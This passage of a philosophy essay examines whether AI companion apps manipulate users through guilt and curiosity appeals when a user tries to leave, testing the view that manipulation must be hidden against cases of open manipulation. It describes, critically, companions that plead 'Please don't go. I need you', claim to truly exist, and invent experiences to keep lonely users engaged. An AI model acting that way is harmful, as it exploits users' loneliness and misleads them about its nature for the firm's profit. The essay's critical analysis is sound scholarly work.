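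The fiction view may clear the firm of lying about the companion's feelings without settling whether the firm treats the user fairly. The user still spends real time with the companion and feels real emotions. Voinea and colleagues, who defend the fiction view, agree that the emotions people feel in response to fiction are real, and they hold companies responsible for harm the companies could have foreseen. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, are more critical of the view but reach a similar conclusion. They find that it offers insight into these conversations but leaves ethical worries such as dependency and exploitation unresolved.

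The defence also assumes that users join the pretence knowingly. But *Chatbot apologies* points out that Mallory's account doesn't require anyone to pretend consciously. This makes the account more plausible as psychology, because few people consciously decide to imagine that a program loves them. It also makes the account a weaker defence for the firm, since people can hardly agree to a pretence they haven't noticed.

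Some users also seem to move from pretending that a chatbot has feelings to believing it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) offers a way to tell the two apart. In what the paper calls imaginative affirmation, a person treats a chatbot's feelings as real in imagination while believing they aren't. This attitude falls short of belief as long as the person doesn't rely on the idea when reasoning about what to do or making plans.

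By that test, one Replika user was close to belief. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reprints a Reddit post in which the user acknowledges that the companion is "an AI, a program, a machine", then asks what will happen to the companion if they can no longer talk to her. The user wants a contingency plan and has stopped chatting for a day because the problem is so troubling. Roberts's observation that people don't worry about chatbots being lonely between conversations is not true of this user.

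Chen and Hiniker found people at various points in between. One man said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". A woman asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me". Another participant's companion told her that its existence was "simply the truth". In such a case, a chatbot the user has come to trust contradicts whatever label the firm has put on the app.

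Voinea and colleagues call companion chat "leaky" fiction. A novel has covers and chapter breaks, whereas a companion's messages arrive in a window that looks like the one people use to text their friends. The companion also remembers last week's conversation and can talk about real places. When one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was lonely on a trip, her companion recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, and she found it. The companion then said it had eaten there with colleagues on a business trip. She knew the business trip was made up, but the restaurant was real, and she felt less lonely for a moment. Voinea and colleagues presume that firms deliberately blur the line between fiction and reality for commercial reasons.

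A handful of interviews and a Reddit post can't show how often users confuse the story with reality, and most may easily keep the two apart. But Monti and colleagues cite earlier research in which lonely people were more inclined than others to see human qualities in nonhuman things. If that holds for companion apps, lonely users, who have the strongest reason to stay, are also the least protected by knowing that the story is made up.

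### One plea in four steps

An invented example can separate the effects of each kind of disclosure. Owen lives alone and chats most nights with Ivy, a companion AI. At half past eleven he writes that he is going to bed, and Ivy replies, "Please don't go. I need you." The firm that runs Ivy wrote this line and sends it whenever a user says goodbye, because it has found that guilt keeps people chatting. The steps that follow change only what Owen is told.

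| Step | What the firm tells Owen | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden appeal | Nothing true. It lets him think that Ivy is a woman he met online. | That Ivy is an AI, that the firm earns from longer chats, why it chose this line, and how well it works |
| 2. Labelled AI | "Ivy is an AI. She has no feelings, and everything she says is made up." | The firm's interest, why it chose this line, and how well it works |
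| 3. Declared interest | The same notice, plus "We earn money from longer chats." | Why it chose this line, and how well it works |
| 4. Fully disclosed appeal | All of this, plus "We wrote this message to make you feel guilty about leaving. Messages like it usually work." | None of the five facts |

Owen can see at every step that someone or something is asking him to stay. At the first step, he is wrong about who is asking, and the firm has deceived him in the most straightforward way.

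The label in the second step removes that false belief but may leave another. Justice Everywhere's *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked* describes a man who knows that his girlfriend is a chatbot but not that the firm designed her displays of emotion to sell him the premium version. The post calls such an AI "undoubtedly" deceptive. That seems right if the man believes the displays are there for his enjoyment. If he has never wondered why they are there, he is ignorant rather than mistaken, and it is harder to say the firm has deceived him, unless the firm meant him to assume something false.

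In the third step Owen knows that the firm profits when he stays, but he may not connect this with the plea. People know that novelists earn money from their books without suspecting each sad scene of being a sales technique. The fourth step makes the connection for him. At the bottom of his screen he now reads:

> Please don't go. I need you.
>
> *We wrote this message to make you feel guilty about leaving. We earn money from longer chats, and messages like this one usually work.*

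If Owen reads this, believes it and stays for another twenty minutes anyway, ignorance of the firm's methods can't be the reason.

The last step would be harder for real firms than it looks. The word "usually" has to be true, and the Jessie experiment wouldn't establish that, because a minority of people who stay much longer can raise the average stay. Owen may also assume that he is an exception, since the sentence is about users in general. A firm with his records might be able to tell him that he had stayed on eight of the last ten nights, which is much harder to dismiss. And if the model had learned to make the plea, the firm could not truthfully claim to have written it to cause guilt. An honest notice might then read: "Our model produced this message. We know that messages like it keep people here, and we have not removed it."

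### How open the real cases are

Judging by their notices and slogans, most of today's companion apps are at the second step, and some don't fully reach it. Character.AI's notice states that the speaker is an AI and that what it says is fiction. Replika's help pages are equally clear, but its promise of a companion "who cares" works against that disclosure. A companion that insists it truly exists moves its user back towards the first step, despite any disclaimer in the small print.

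Some of the pleas are more plainly appeals than others. "Please don't leave" and the grabbed arm are as plain as an appeal can be. The "one more thing" line is less plain because it contains no request to stay. It gives the user a reason to ask a question, and asking it keeps them in the conversation.

Some features outside the conversation are more open than any of the pleas. When an app offers coins for a daily visit, users can see what the firm wants and how it is trying to get it, although they may not know how well the offer works. In an emotional message from a companion, the stated reason is that the companion wants the user there, and the firm's reason appears, if at all, in a separate document.

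## The view that manipulation must be hidden

Some philosophers think manipulation has to be hidden from its target, so they would conclude that the firm has not manipulated Owen if he reads the full notice under Ivy's plea and stays anyway. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, calls this the covertness thesis and argues that it is false.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an influential defence of the thesis in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, though they were thinking mainly of targeted advertising rather than companion AI. They define manipulating someone as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. These may be biases that nearly everyone shares or something personal, such as a particular fear. They call an influence covert if the target isn't consciously aware of it and "couldn't easily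 become aware of" it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision.

The second condition matters because a tired user may answer "Please don't leave, I need you!" without noticing that it plays on guilt, but could probably realize this if they stopped to ask why they were still typing. Read strictly, the definition therefore excludes the bluntest farewell appeals, even when they catch the user off guard. Elsewhere in the same paper, Susser and colleagues use a looser test: an influence is hidden if the target isn't conscious of the manipulator's strategy at the time. Under that test, the tired user has been manipulated.

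On either test, being hidden is only one requirement for manipulation. In Klenk's example, a patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating the patient.

The philosopher Joel Rudinow had already drawn the contrast behind the thesis in 1978, when he remarked that persuasion and coercion both seem open, whereas manipulation seems "in some way more mysterious about it". Klenk cites this as an early suggestion of the thesis, but Rudinow did not go on to require that manipulation be hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his final definition was influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and people can play on a weakness openly. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) takes a different idea from Rudinow's article, that of manoeuvring another person into a situation with very few options.

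### What has to be hidden

A manipulator might hide the act of influence, the intention behind it, or its mechanism. A cafeteria manager who puts the salads at eye level hides the act, since customers see the food but don't realise that anyone is steering them. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified. Iago hides his intention from Othello, who knows that Iago is advising him but takes him for a friend. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) describes a hidden mechanism. A drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers can see the colour and know that the company wants to sell pills, but they don't realise that the colour makes the pills seem stronger.

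Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden disagree about what must be hidden. Susser and colleagues ask whether the target is aware of the manipulator's strategy, which seems to include the mechanism. Radim Bělohrad, whose 2019 paper is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers only the manipulator's intention. He holds that manipulators always misrepresent their motives.

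These versions can classify the same farewell appeal differently. Suppose a user knows that a companion firm wants longer chats and sends the "one more thing" line for that reason, but doesn't know how strongly an unanswered question can keep people in a conversation. Only the mechanism is hidden, so Susser and colleagues could call the message manipulative, but Bělohrad could not. The fully disclosed appeal doesn't hide the act, the intention or the mechanism, so it isn't manipulative under any version.

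Hiding something also isn't quite the same as deceiving someone about it. Klenk argues that the covertness thesis makes all manipulation deceptive in a broad sense, because the manipulator misleads the target about aims or methods. Cohen disagrees. In Cohen's example, Nicole asks her neighbour Isaac to help her make a shelf. She does need one, but her real aim is to restore his confidence after a stroke. Cohen thinks she manipulates him without deceiving him, because neighbours don't owe each other a full account of their motives. But Nicole intends Isaac to misunderstand why she is asking, so anyone who counts every intentionally caused false belief as deception will side with Klenk here.

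Another question is whether the hiding has to succeed. If the Trojans had found the soldiers inside the horse, would the Greeks have manipulated them or only tried to? Susser and colleagues call *attempted* covertness central to manipulation, but add that manipulators have succeeded only "when their target is unaware of their machinations". Klenk takes this to mean that manipulation requires successful hiding. Susser and colleagues' two remarks are easier to reconcile if manipulation is like deception. Someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has tried and failed to deceive. Likewise, an influence that someone tries to hide would be attempted manipulation, and it would be actual manipulation only if it stayed hidden.

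### Why the view is attractive

The thesis fits much of what people say about manipulation. They compare the manipulator to a puppeteer working out of sight, and people who have been manipulated often realise it only afterwards. Susser and colleagues describe the feeling as having been "played". Someone robbed at gunpoint may be furious but is unlikely to feel played, because the robber made the situation clear.

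The thesis also helps explain what is bad about manipulation. For Susser and colleagues, people govern themselves when they act for reasons they recognise and could endorse. Other people influence them constantly, but they can normally allow for the influences they know about. Because they can't allow for a hidden influence, it may lead them towards ends they haven't chosen or make them act on reasons that aren't really their own. On this account, even well-meant manipulation does some harm. A man whose friend secretly steers him into eating better will be healthier, but he will understand his own behaviour less well.

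Susser and colleagues discuss a practice that closely resembles a farewell appeal. When Uber drivers tried to leave the app, it reminded them of their progress towards an earnings goal, exploiting their wish to finish what they had started. They include this among their warnings about where technology is heading, but do not say it must be manipulation, since many people probably understand what they are facing. By the same reasoning, a companion app would not be manipulating users who know exactly why it is begging them to stay.

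Klenk and Hancock's *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) challenges this explanation of the harm. It argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces anyone's autonomy. This objection does not refute the definition, since manipulation could still have to be hidden even if its harm had another source. But it removes one of the main reasons for adopting the definition.

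Another attraction of the thesis is that it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuaders and coercers normally want their targets to know what is going on, because an argument or threat has to be understood to work. Klenk opposes the thesis but credits it with solving what he calls the demarcation dilemma. Coercion takes away much of a person's agency, which is why people usually excuse someone who acted under a threat. Manipulation also seems to involve control. But if a manipulator works entirely in the open and the target goes along willingly, it is hard to say what the manipulator did wrong. If the target goes along unwillingly, the manipulator seems to have coerced them. Either way, manipulation is no longer a distinct category. The thesis solves this problem by requiring the influence to be hidden, so that the target acts willingly but without knowing something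 important.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because many cases fall between willing agreement and coercion. A man who visits his sulking brother to get some peace goes reluctantly, but nobody forces him. People can also agree willingly to things that wrong them, as Mia does when she accepts Tom's terms for staying late at his parties because she dreads her empty flat. Anyone who gives up the covertness thesis still has to explain how open manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion, but the dilemma doesn't show that they can't.

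### People who can see what is happening

The main evidence against the thesis is a set of cases where someone seems to manipulate a person who is fully aware of it. The best known comes from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that she will make her parents "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels the trip.

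This is the version Barnhill published in 2014, which Klenk quotes. It is a better counterexample than the one in an earlier workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. In the draft, Janice's trip is to Brazil, and Mike objects because he thinks she should save her money. He talks only about fear, so he is hiding his real reason, and a defender of the thesis could say that this is what makes him manipulative. In the published version, the fear is his real reason. Even in the draft, Barnhill wrote that Janice might be "lucidly aware" of what her father was doing and how. Barnhill regards hiding as a favourite technique of manipulators rather than part of what manipulation is.

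In a nastier case from Moti Gorin, which Klenk also quotes, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of being drunk, "all the while making no secret of his intentions". After a stressful event she gives in, starts missing work and loses the promotion. The rival hides neither what he is doing nor why, and a recovering alcoholic would already understand how this kind of temptation works.

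Klenk's own example is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who is about to turn 30. She has no plans to have children, but she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk finds it especially disturbing that the advertisements work on someone who understands them so well.

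Zaire's case is the least convincing of the three. A company that advertises nappies to women of about 30 probably wants to reach women who are already expecting a baby, and may not intend to change anyone's mind about having one. If so, her doubts are a side effect, and manipulation is normally thought to be intentional. Zaire may also understand targeted advertising in general without noticing how a particular picture of a baby affects her. Neither problem arises for Gorin's rival, who intends the relapse he causes.

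Ordinary usage is divided on whether manipulation must be hidden. People compare manipulators to puppeteers, which suggests hidden control, but they also call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, and these are hard to miss. In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, participants who rated chatbot farewells scored even the bluntest pleas as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. This is only weak evidence against the view that manipulation must be hidden, because the participants were reading someone else's conversation and had been asked about manipulation, so they may have noticed something they thought the user would miss.

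### Does manipulation disappear when someone discovers it?

Klenk doesn't want to rely only on intuitions about cases, so he also argues from what the thesis implies. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. An influence manipulates someone only if it stays hidden from them.
2. So if the target had uncovered the influence, it would not have been manipulation.
3. But whether an act is manipulation depends on what the manipulator does, and not on whether the target happens to see through it.
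4. So the first premise, which is the covertness thesis, is false.

Klenk illustrates the second step with a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride by asking what colleagues would think if they saw that car. If the customer sees through this, the thesis implies that there was no manipulation, although the salesman would have done the same to a more gullible customer. The customer might also see through it by luck, and it seems odd that luck could determine whether the salesman's act was manipulation.

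A second argument starts from the same implication and concerns blame:

1. If uncovering an influence stops it from being manipulation, then people who are able to uncover an influence are able to prevent the manipulation.
2. People who can prevent it in this way plausibly have an obligation to do so.
3. So some victims of manipulation have failed morally by not uncovering it.
4. That is the wrong conclusion about victims, so the covertness thesis must be false.

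Klenk also worries that if awareness makes manipulation disappear, governments may choose to educate the public instead of regulating the firms, because education is usually politically easier.

The argument about blame is the weaker of the two, because its second premise is doubtful. People aren't normally responsible for a wrong done to them just because they could have prevented it. A woman who could have prevented a burglary by locking her window had no moral obligation to anyone to lock it, and the burglar is no less guilty. The practical worry also doesn't apply well to Susser and colleagues, who recommend limits on digital surveillance as well as greater awareness. They deny that notifying people is enough to neutralise manipulation, because people would need to understand who is manipulating them, by what strategy and why.

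The first argument is harder to assess. Its third premise isn't true of deception, which also depends partly on the victim. If a man falsely says that the trains have stopped and nobody believes him, he hasn't deceived anyone. People don't find this puzzling, and they still blame him for lying. A defender of the thesis can likewise say that the car salesman tried to manipulate a customer and failed.

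But the comparison with deception doesn't hold for emotional appeals, the cases that matter most here. A lie works by making people believe it, so it fails on those who see through it, while an emotional appeal may still work on them. Janice can see exactly what her father, Mike, is doing and still feel too guilty to go to New York. It is natural to say that the manipulation failed when the customer sees through the salesman and walks away. It is much less natural to say this about Mike, who used guilt to make Janice cancel her trip.

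The thesis that manipulation must be hidden is most plausible if knowing about an influence gives people control over it. Susser and colleagues suggest that it does when they write that an influence, once known, becomes a regular part of how the person decides. Janice's knowledge is part of her deliberation. She may think "he is guilt-tripping me again" even as she gives in. But she lacks an effective way to discount the guilt, and knowing where it came from may not give her one.

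### Is it enough to try to hide the influence?

A defender could avoid the argument about discovery by weakening the thesis so that manipulation requires only an attempt to hide the influence. The salesman would then have manipulated even the customer who saw through him, and the customer's luck and vigilance would no longer matter. Klenk says that Susser and colleagues reject this reply, but their remark about attempted covertness suggests they are closer to it than he allows. They suspect that many apparent cases of open manipulation are really failed attempts to hide it. An example would be a father who exaggerates his worries to get his way but doesn't fool his daughter.

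Gorin's rival would not count as a manipulator under the weaker thesis, because he never tries to hide anything. Neither would the firm that explains its plea to Owen. The weaker thesis can account for clumsy manipulators, but it gives the same answer as the original thesis about anyone who is open from the start, and these are the disputed cases.

The weaker thesis also creates a new difficulty for companion AI, since it would not count influence as manipulation if nobody tried to hide it. A model may learn to plead without anyone at the firm asking for it, and users may then not know what is keeping them in the conversation. The original definition has a similar problem because it requires someone to intend the influence, but the weaker thesis also requires an intention to hide it, which may be even harder to find.

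In a related definition from 2020, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gregory Whitfield says that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. This would explain why a hint often seems more manipulative than a demand. It fits the "one more thing" line well, since a firm can say that the companion was just being chatty. But the encyclopedia's entry, revised in March 2026, questions whether all manipulation is deniable. Nagging is a standard example of manipulation, yet a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone couldn't plausibly deny wanting one. A fully disclosed appeal is not deniable either, because the firm has put its intention in writing.

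Defenders might instead distinguish between behaving manipulatively and manipulating someone. Susser and colleagues say something like this about people who often tempt others openly. They think it is natural to call such people manipulative because they frequently attempt manipulation, even though they succeed only when the target is unaware. Klenk has some sympathy for the distinction but doesn't think it saves the thesis, which its defenders use to criticise what technology firms do rather than to describe what happens to users. The distinction also has the strange implication that the rival in Gorin's case manipulated no one, even though he behaved manipulatively and got exactly what he wanted by doing so.

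### Is something still hidden?

One can also defend the thesis by arguing that the open cases aren't completely open. Bělohrad accepts that a victim may see through a manipulator and still give in. In a passage Cohen quotes, he says the real question is "whether the manipulator can be truly explicit about her intentions". Janice may see what Mike is doing, but perhaps his guilt trip would fail if he announced, "I am now going to make you feel guilty so that you cancel your trip."

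Cohen gives two answers. The first is that this is the wrong test. The pressure on the target comes from the guilt-inducing behaviour, which can work whether or not the target understands it. Someone who only announced that they could behave this way would exert no pressure, so announcements alone unsurprisingly don't manipulate people. The second answer is that some influences still work when fully announced. Cohen points to growing evidence that placebo pills can work even when doctors tell patients that the pills are placebos.

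The placebo example shows less than Cohen wants, because the patient hopes the pill will work and has agreed to try it, which makes this a strange case of manipulation. But it does show that an influence can work on people who know what it is. A fully disclosed appeal combines the two things Cohen separates, since the firm both makes the plea and announces its purpose. Bělohrad thinks a manipulator can't be so explicit. Owen's case shows that a firm could at least try, though experiments would be needed to find out whether the plea would still work.

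Perhaps the strength of the effect remains hidden. Janice knows that her father is using guilt, but she may not realise how much it affects her. Klenk considers a version of this reply for Zaire and one other case, namely that the influence works through feelings the victim may not be fully aware of. He answers with two further examples, one of which is Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to make her angry but still comes away more resentful. This doesn't really answer the reply, since Marianne may also underestimate how much the posts affect her.

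His other example, from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, doesn't depend on the victims being unaware of their own feelings. In their account, Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to any African American soldiers who defected. The soldiers knew that this was a trick. But white soldiers could not be sure that their comrades knew this, or that none of their comrades believed the racist idea that Black soldiers would defect. The resulting distrust led the army to withdraw the African American units. The propaganda worked even on people who saw through it, because they worried about how others would respond. This is a real problem for the covertness thesis, although a defender might answer that the soldiers weren't manipulated at all, since their worry about what their comrades believed was reasonable.

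A better reason to reject the reply about strength is that some people know very well how strongly an influence affects them. Cohen describes a daughter whose mother responds to her trivial decisions by recalling the hardships of raising her. The daughter easily sees through this but admits that it tends to work on her. If Owen's firm tells him that he has stayed on eight of the last ten nights, he too has a good idea of the plea's strength. It would be odd if that information alone ended the manipulation.

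The reply also implies that much honest persuasion is hidden. Nobody knows exactly how strongly any influence affects them, whether it is a good argument or a guilt trip. A voter who changes her mind after a debate may not know how much the evidence moved her and how much the speaker's pleasant voice did. If such ignorance were enough to make an influence hidden, the thesis could no longer separate manipulation from persuasion, which was its main theoretical advantage.

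### Open manipulation under another name

Defenders can also accept that these influences are completely open but deny that they are manipulation. Bělohrad classifies them as coercion, on the grounds that if someone sees what is happening and still can't resist, the influence must have been irresistible.

Cohen replies with several arguments about seduction, which is often open. If open seduction were coercion, a man who had an affair could escape all blame by showing that someone had openly seduced him, and sex that followed an open seduction would count as rape, because the person seduced would not have consented. Neither conclusion is credible. Cohen also points out that very mild influences can be effective. Drug companies send attractive sales representatives to charm doctors into prescribing their products. The doctors know what the representatives want, yet the method works well enough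 for companies to keep paying for it. Still, nobody would say that a doctor who enjoyed the attention had been coerced.

In Cohen's other example, adapted from Rudinow, a wife who wants her husband to stay at home seduces him, and he knows why. He enjoys this so much that he starts pretending he needs to go out. She notices and carries on anyway. If open manipulation were coercion, each of them would be coercing the other in an arrangement that both are happy to continue.

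Cohen adds that knowing about an influence usually gives people more control over it. If an open guilt trip were coercive, the same guilt trip would be even more coercive when hidden, so hidden manipulation would be coercion too. Together these arguments are convincing. Some open influences may be too strong for anyone to reasonably resist, and perhaps a severe addiction could make an offer of a drink close to force. But most guilt trips are not like that, and people can give in to an influence they could have resisted.

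Mike certainly puts *pressure* on Janice, and a defender could use that milder label, but it doesn't show that he isn't manipulating her. In a well-known medical example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, a doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best but finds it awkward to refuse. Faden and her co-authors describe this as pressure too, but they offer it as an example of manipulation.

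The same is true of exploitation. Gorin's rival clearly exploits his colleague's alcoholism, and a firm that pleads with lonely users may be exploiting their loneliness. But Susser and colleagues include exploiting vulnerabilities in their definition of manipulation, so they can't treat the two as alternatives. On their account, the rival's behaviour has every feature of manipulation except concealment. They would need a further reason to think this difference puts it in another category.

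One reason to limit the word "manipulation" to hidden influence is that hidden influence harms self-understanding. The customer who buys the blue pills doesn't know why they seemed stronger, whereas Janice knows why she cancelled her trip. If "manipulation" means influence that leaves people mistaken or ignorant about their own reasons, then Janice's father didn't manipulate her. This is a coherent way to use the word, and it picks out an important kind of influence.

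The philosopher Allen Wood, writing about advertising, found it "more appalling than reassuring" that people can be manipulated without being deceived. Klenk objects that, on the covertness thesis, anyone who reacts this way to open manipulation has misunderstood the word. That is hard to believe when so many people describe guilt trips as manipulative. The thesis also has an implausible implication in Owen's case. If the firm sent the same plea to two users, made both feel equally guilty and kept both for the same twenty minutes, it would have manipulated only the one who hadn't understood the notice.

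The replies therefore defend the view that manipulation must be hidden only as a choice to use the word "manipulation" more narrowly than most people do. Klenk prefers a definition based on whether the influencer cares about revealing reasons to the target, while others would keep hidden and open manipulation as separate concepts.

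## Definitions of manipulation that allow it to be open

If manipulation can happen in plain view, something other than concealment must set it apart from persuasion and coercion. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, and these give different verdicts on the firm that explains its plea to Owen. A second message helps to bring out the differences. Suppose that on another night, when Owen says he is going to bed, Ivy answers with a FOMO appeal:

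> Before you go, I want to say one more thing.
>
> *We wrote this message to make you curious, so that you would stay. We earn money from longer chats, and messages like this one usually work.*

Owen knows that Ivy is an AI without feelings, and he reads and believes the notice each time. Both appeals are fully disclosed, although the firm has not said what the "one more thing" is.

### Leading someone into a mistake

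Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* compares a manipulator to someone adjusting levers in another person's mind, one each for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts, and should make things stand out only as much as they matter. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals.

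In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knows what he wants, so the sulking gives her no new information. It only makes her give his preference more weight than he thinks it should have. She may see exactly what he is doing, and Noggle says that such tactics can succeed even when people are quite aware of them.

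Stirring someone's feelings is not manipulative in itself. Noggle calls it counselling when a speaker describes starving children vividly so that a listener will feel as sad as the speaker thinks the facts warrant. Barnhill makes a similar point with a second version of the example in which Janice's father used guilt to stop her holiday. In this version, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father keeps telling her that it was wrong, and she feels guilty and returns the money. Barnhill doesn't count this as manipulation, because the father thinks the guilt he causes is of the right kind and degree. On this approach, whether Ivy's plea is manipulative depends on whether Owen has anything to feel guilty about.

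### Is guilt toward a chatbot ever fitting?

Guilt fits when a person has wronged someone or let them down. Owen's guilt fits only if Ivy is something a person can wrong, and he wrongs her by going to bed. By the firm's own account she has no feelings, so it is hard to see how his leaving could be bad for her.

If Owen feels guilty anyway, he is like a passenger who knows that flying is safe and is still afraid. The notice makes his mistake clearer but may not remove the feeling. A false belief that Ivy will be sad would at least make sense of his guilt, but he no longer has that belief.

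Noggle judges the mistake by what the influencer thinks is ideal for the target. The firm has told Owen that Ivy has no feelings, so it presumably thinks he has no reason to feel guilty toward her. It has also told him that it is trying to make him feel guilty. By telling him both things, the firm has in effect admitted to what Noggle would call manipulation.

A defender of the firm might say that Owen's guilt is a response to fiction, like sadness at a film. Barnhill allows that even excessive sadness may be the ideal response to a sad film, so some guilt may be the ideal response to a character who begs. But emotions should also draw attention to things only as much as those things matter, and someone who cries at a film still leaves in time for the last train. If Owen stays up because of Ivy's plea, something that matters only in the story has outweighed his sleep. The exception would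 be a user who wants the story to keep him up like this and would be disappointed if Ivy let him go.

Now suppose Owen had promised Ivy at ten o'clock to stay until midnight. Breaking a promise is a normal reason for guilt. But a promise gives someone a claim, which they can insist on or waive. If Ivy has no interests or will of her own, nobody holds that claim and Owen hasn't let her down, though he may be annoyed with himself for breaking his word.

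Guilt toward a person would fit if Owen had broken a promise to them. He might, for example, have told his sister that he would use Ivy tonight to rehearse a difficult conversation with their father, and then not done it. A message reminding him of that promise would be like the father's words about the stolen money. But "I need you" doesn't mention a promise, and the firm sends it to everyone who says goodbye. If it reaches someone with a promise to keep, the guilt fits only by accident. On Noggle's definition the firm has still acted manipulatively, just as a liar has still lied if the statement happens to be true.

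Some people think that AI systems may have interests, and the view that minds emerge in conversations with chatbots would give Ivy some moral standing. But Owen's guilt would be appropriate only if she had an interest in this conversation continuing after 11:30. A language model normally does nothing between messages, so a reply in the morning may be no worse for her than a reply in a minute. Even people, who certainly have interests, can't usually complain when a friend goes to bed. If Ivy had interests, guilt might be appropriate for a user who tormented her, or perhaps one who deleted her. A small chance that she has interests might justify a polite goodbye, but hardly enough guilt to keep someone awake.

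So guilt about ending a chat is almost never fitting, and Noggle's definition counts the fully disclosed guilt appeal as manipulation. The definition's main weakness is that it exempts sincere people. Noggle accepts that an advertiser who sincerely believes in the feelings an advertisement creates does not manipulate anyone. By the same reasoning, Janice's father would not be manipulating her in the published version of the holiday example, since he thinks she should feel guilty. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) treats Noggle's account as the most significant of those that focus on the influencer. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which the father would be manipulating Janice if the guilt was in fact excessive, even if he was sincere. Owen's firm is manipulative by both standards.

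### Curiosity and weakness of will

Noggle's early account also has difficulty with pressure. A father who buys his daughter a phone to stop her nagging may have made no mistake, if a quiet house is worth the price to him. *Interpersonal Manipulation* objects that the account fails on pressure tactics and doesn't explain what unites the norms that manipulators get people to violate.

Noggle answers in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning against their own judgement about what is best. If the father thinks he should refuse and gives in anyway, he does make a mistake. All manipulation can then be understood as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake in what they believe, feel or choose. Noggle developed this "Mistake Account" in a 2025 book.

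The addition matters for the FOMO appeal because Owen's curiosity is less clearly misplaced than his guilt. Curiosity fits when there is something worth finding out, as there would be if Owen had asked Ivy to remind him about the dentist and that reminder was the "one more thing". But the model usually hasn't written the message yet, so the firm doesn't know whether it will be worth hearing. The firm sends the line because an unanswered question feels important whatever the answer is. In doing so, the firm is trying to make something stand out more than it has reason to think it should.

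Owen may also be acting against his own judgement. If he thinks he ought to be asleep and types "what is it?" anyway, he has given in to temptation, and *Manipulative Actions* already counted tempting someone as a form of manipulation. If he thinks finding out is worth another minute, he isn't acting against his judgement. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the FOMO appeal made people more curious but didn't make more chat seem more enjoyable, so expected enjoyment probably wasn't why most of them stayed. This is only a small hint about which case is more common, because the researchers did not ask whether people thought they ought to leave.

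Dunstan (2023) describes a similar trick in *Manipulation and Influence*. A website promises to reveal what happened to a well-known figure from the reader's childhood, then makes the reader click through fifty pages of advertisements to find out. The reader surely understands the trick by the tenth page, and may carry on because stopping would waste the first ten.

The claim about weakness of will is open to doubt. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it remains to be seen whether the claim will convince people, and cites Cohen as a critic. Many of the participants who answered Jessie's plea politely and then repeated their goodbye seem to have made no mistake, since they probably thought politeness was worth a few seconds. The entry also mentions a worry that people experience manipulation as a violation, which the word "mistake" doesn't quite capture. Owen would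 have a different complaint about the firm than about a badly designed alarm clock, though both might lead him into a mistake about when to sleep.

### Barnhill's amendment about self-interest

Barnhill accepts that manipulation makes people fall short of an ideal but thinks Noggle's version of this idea covers too much. In one of her invented cases, an adviser tells President George W. Bush that approving harsh policies will help him win re-election. Bush approves them because he cares too much about winning and too little about the people they will hurt. He has fallen short of several ideals, yet the adviser seems to have given him advice rather than manipulated him. Barnhill suggests this is because excessive self-interest usually serves the person who has it, whereas excessive guilt does not.

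Her definition from 2014, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, has three parts. One person manipulates another if:

- they directly influence the other person's beliefs, desires or emotions;
- this makes the other person fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion; and
- falling short in this way is typically not in that person's self-interest, or is unlikely to be in the present situation.

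The word "directly" excludes cases such as secretly drugging someone to make them agreeable. Barnhill's earlier draft also required the influence to be intentional and used the manipulator's own ideals as the standard, but the 2014 wording includes neither. So Janice's father can manipulate her even if he sincerely thinks she should feel guilty.

The draft includes Rudinow's original version of the seduction case that Cohen adapted, which is a close human counterpart to an AI's fully disclosed appeal. In it, the husband accuses his wife of trying to manipulate him into staying at home, and she immediately admits it. Barnhill agrees with Rudinow that this still seems like manipulation, because the wife is playing on something people ordinarily consider a weakness.

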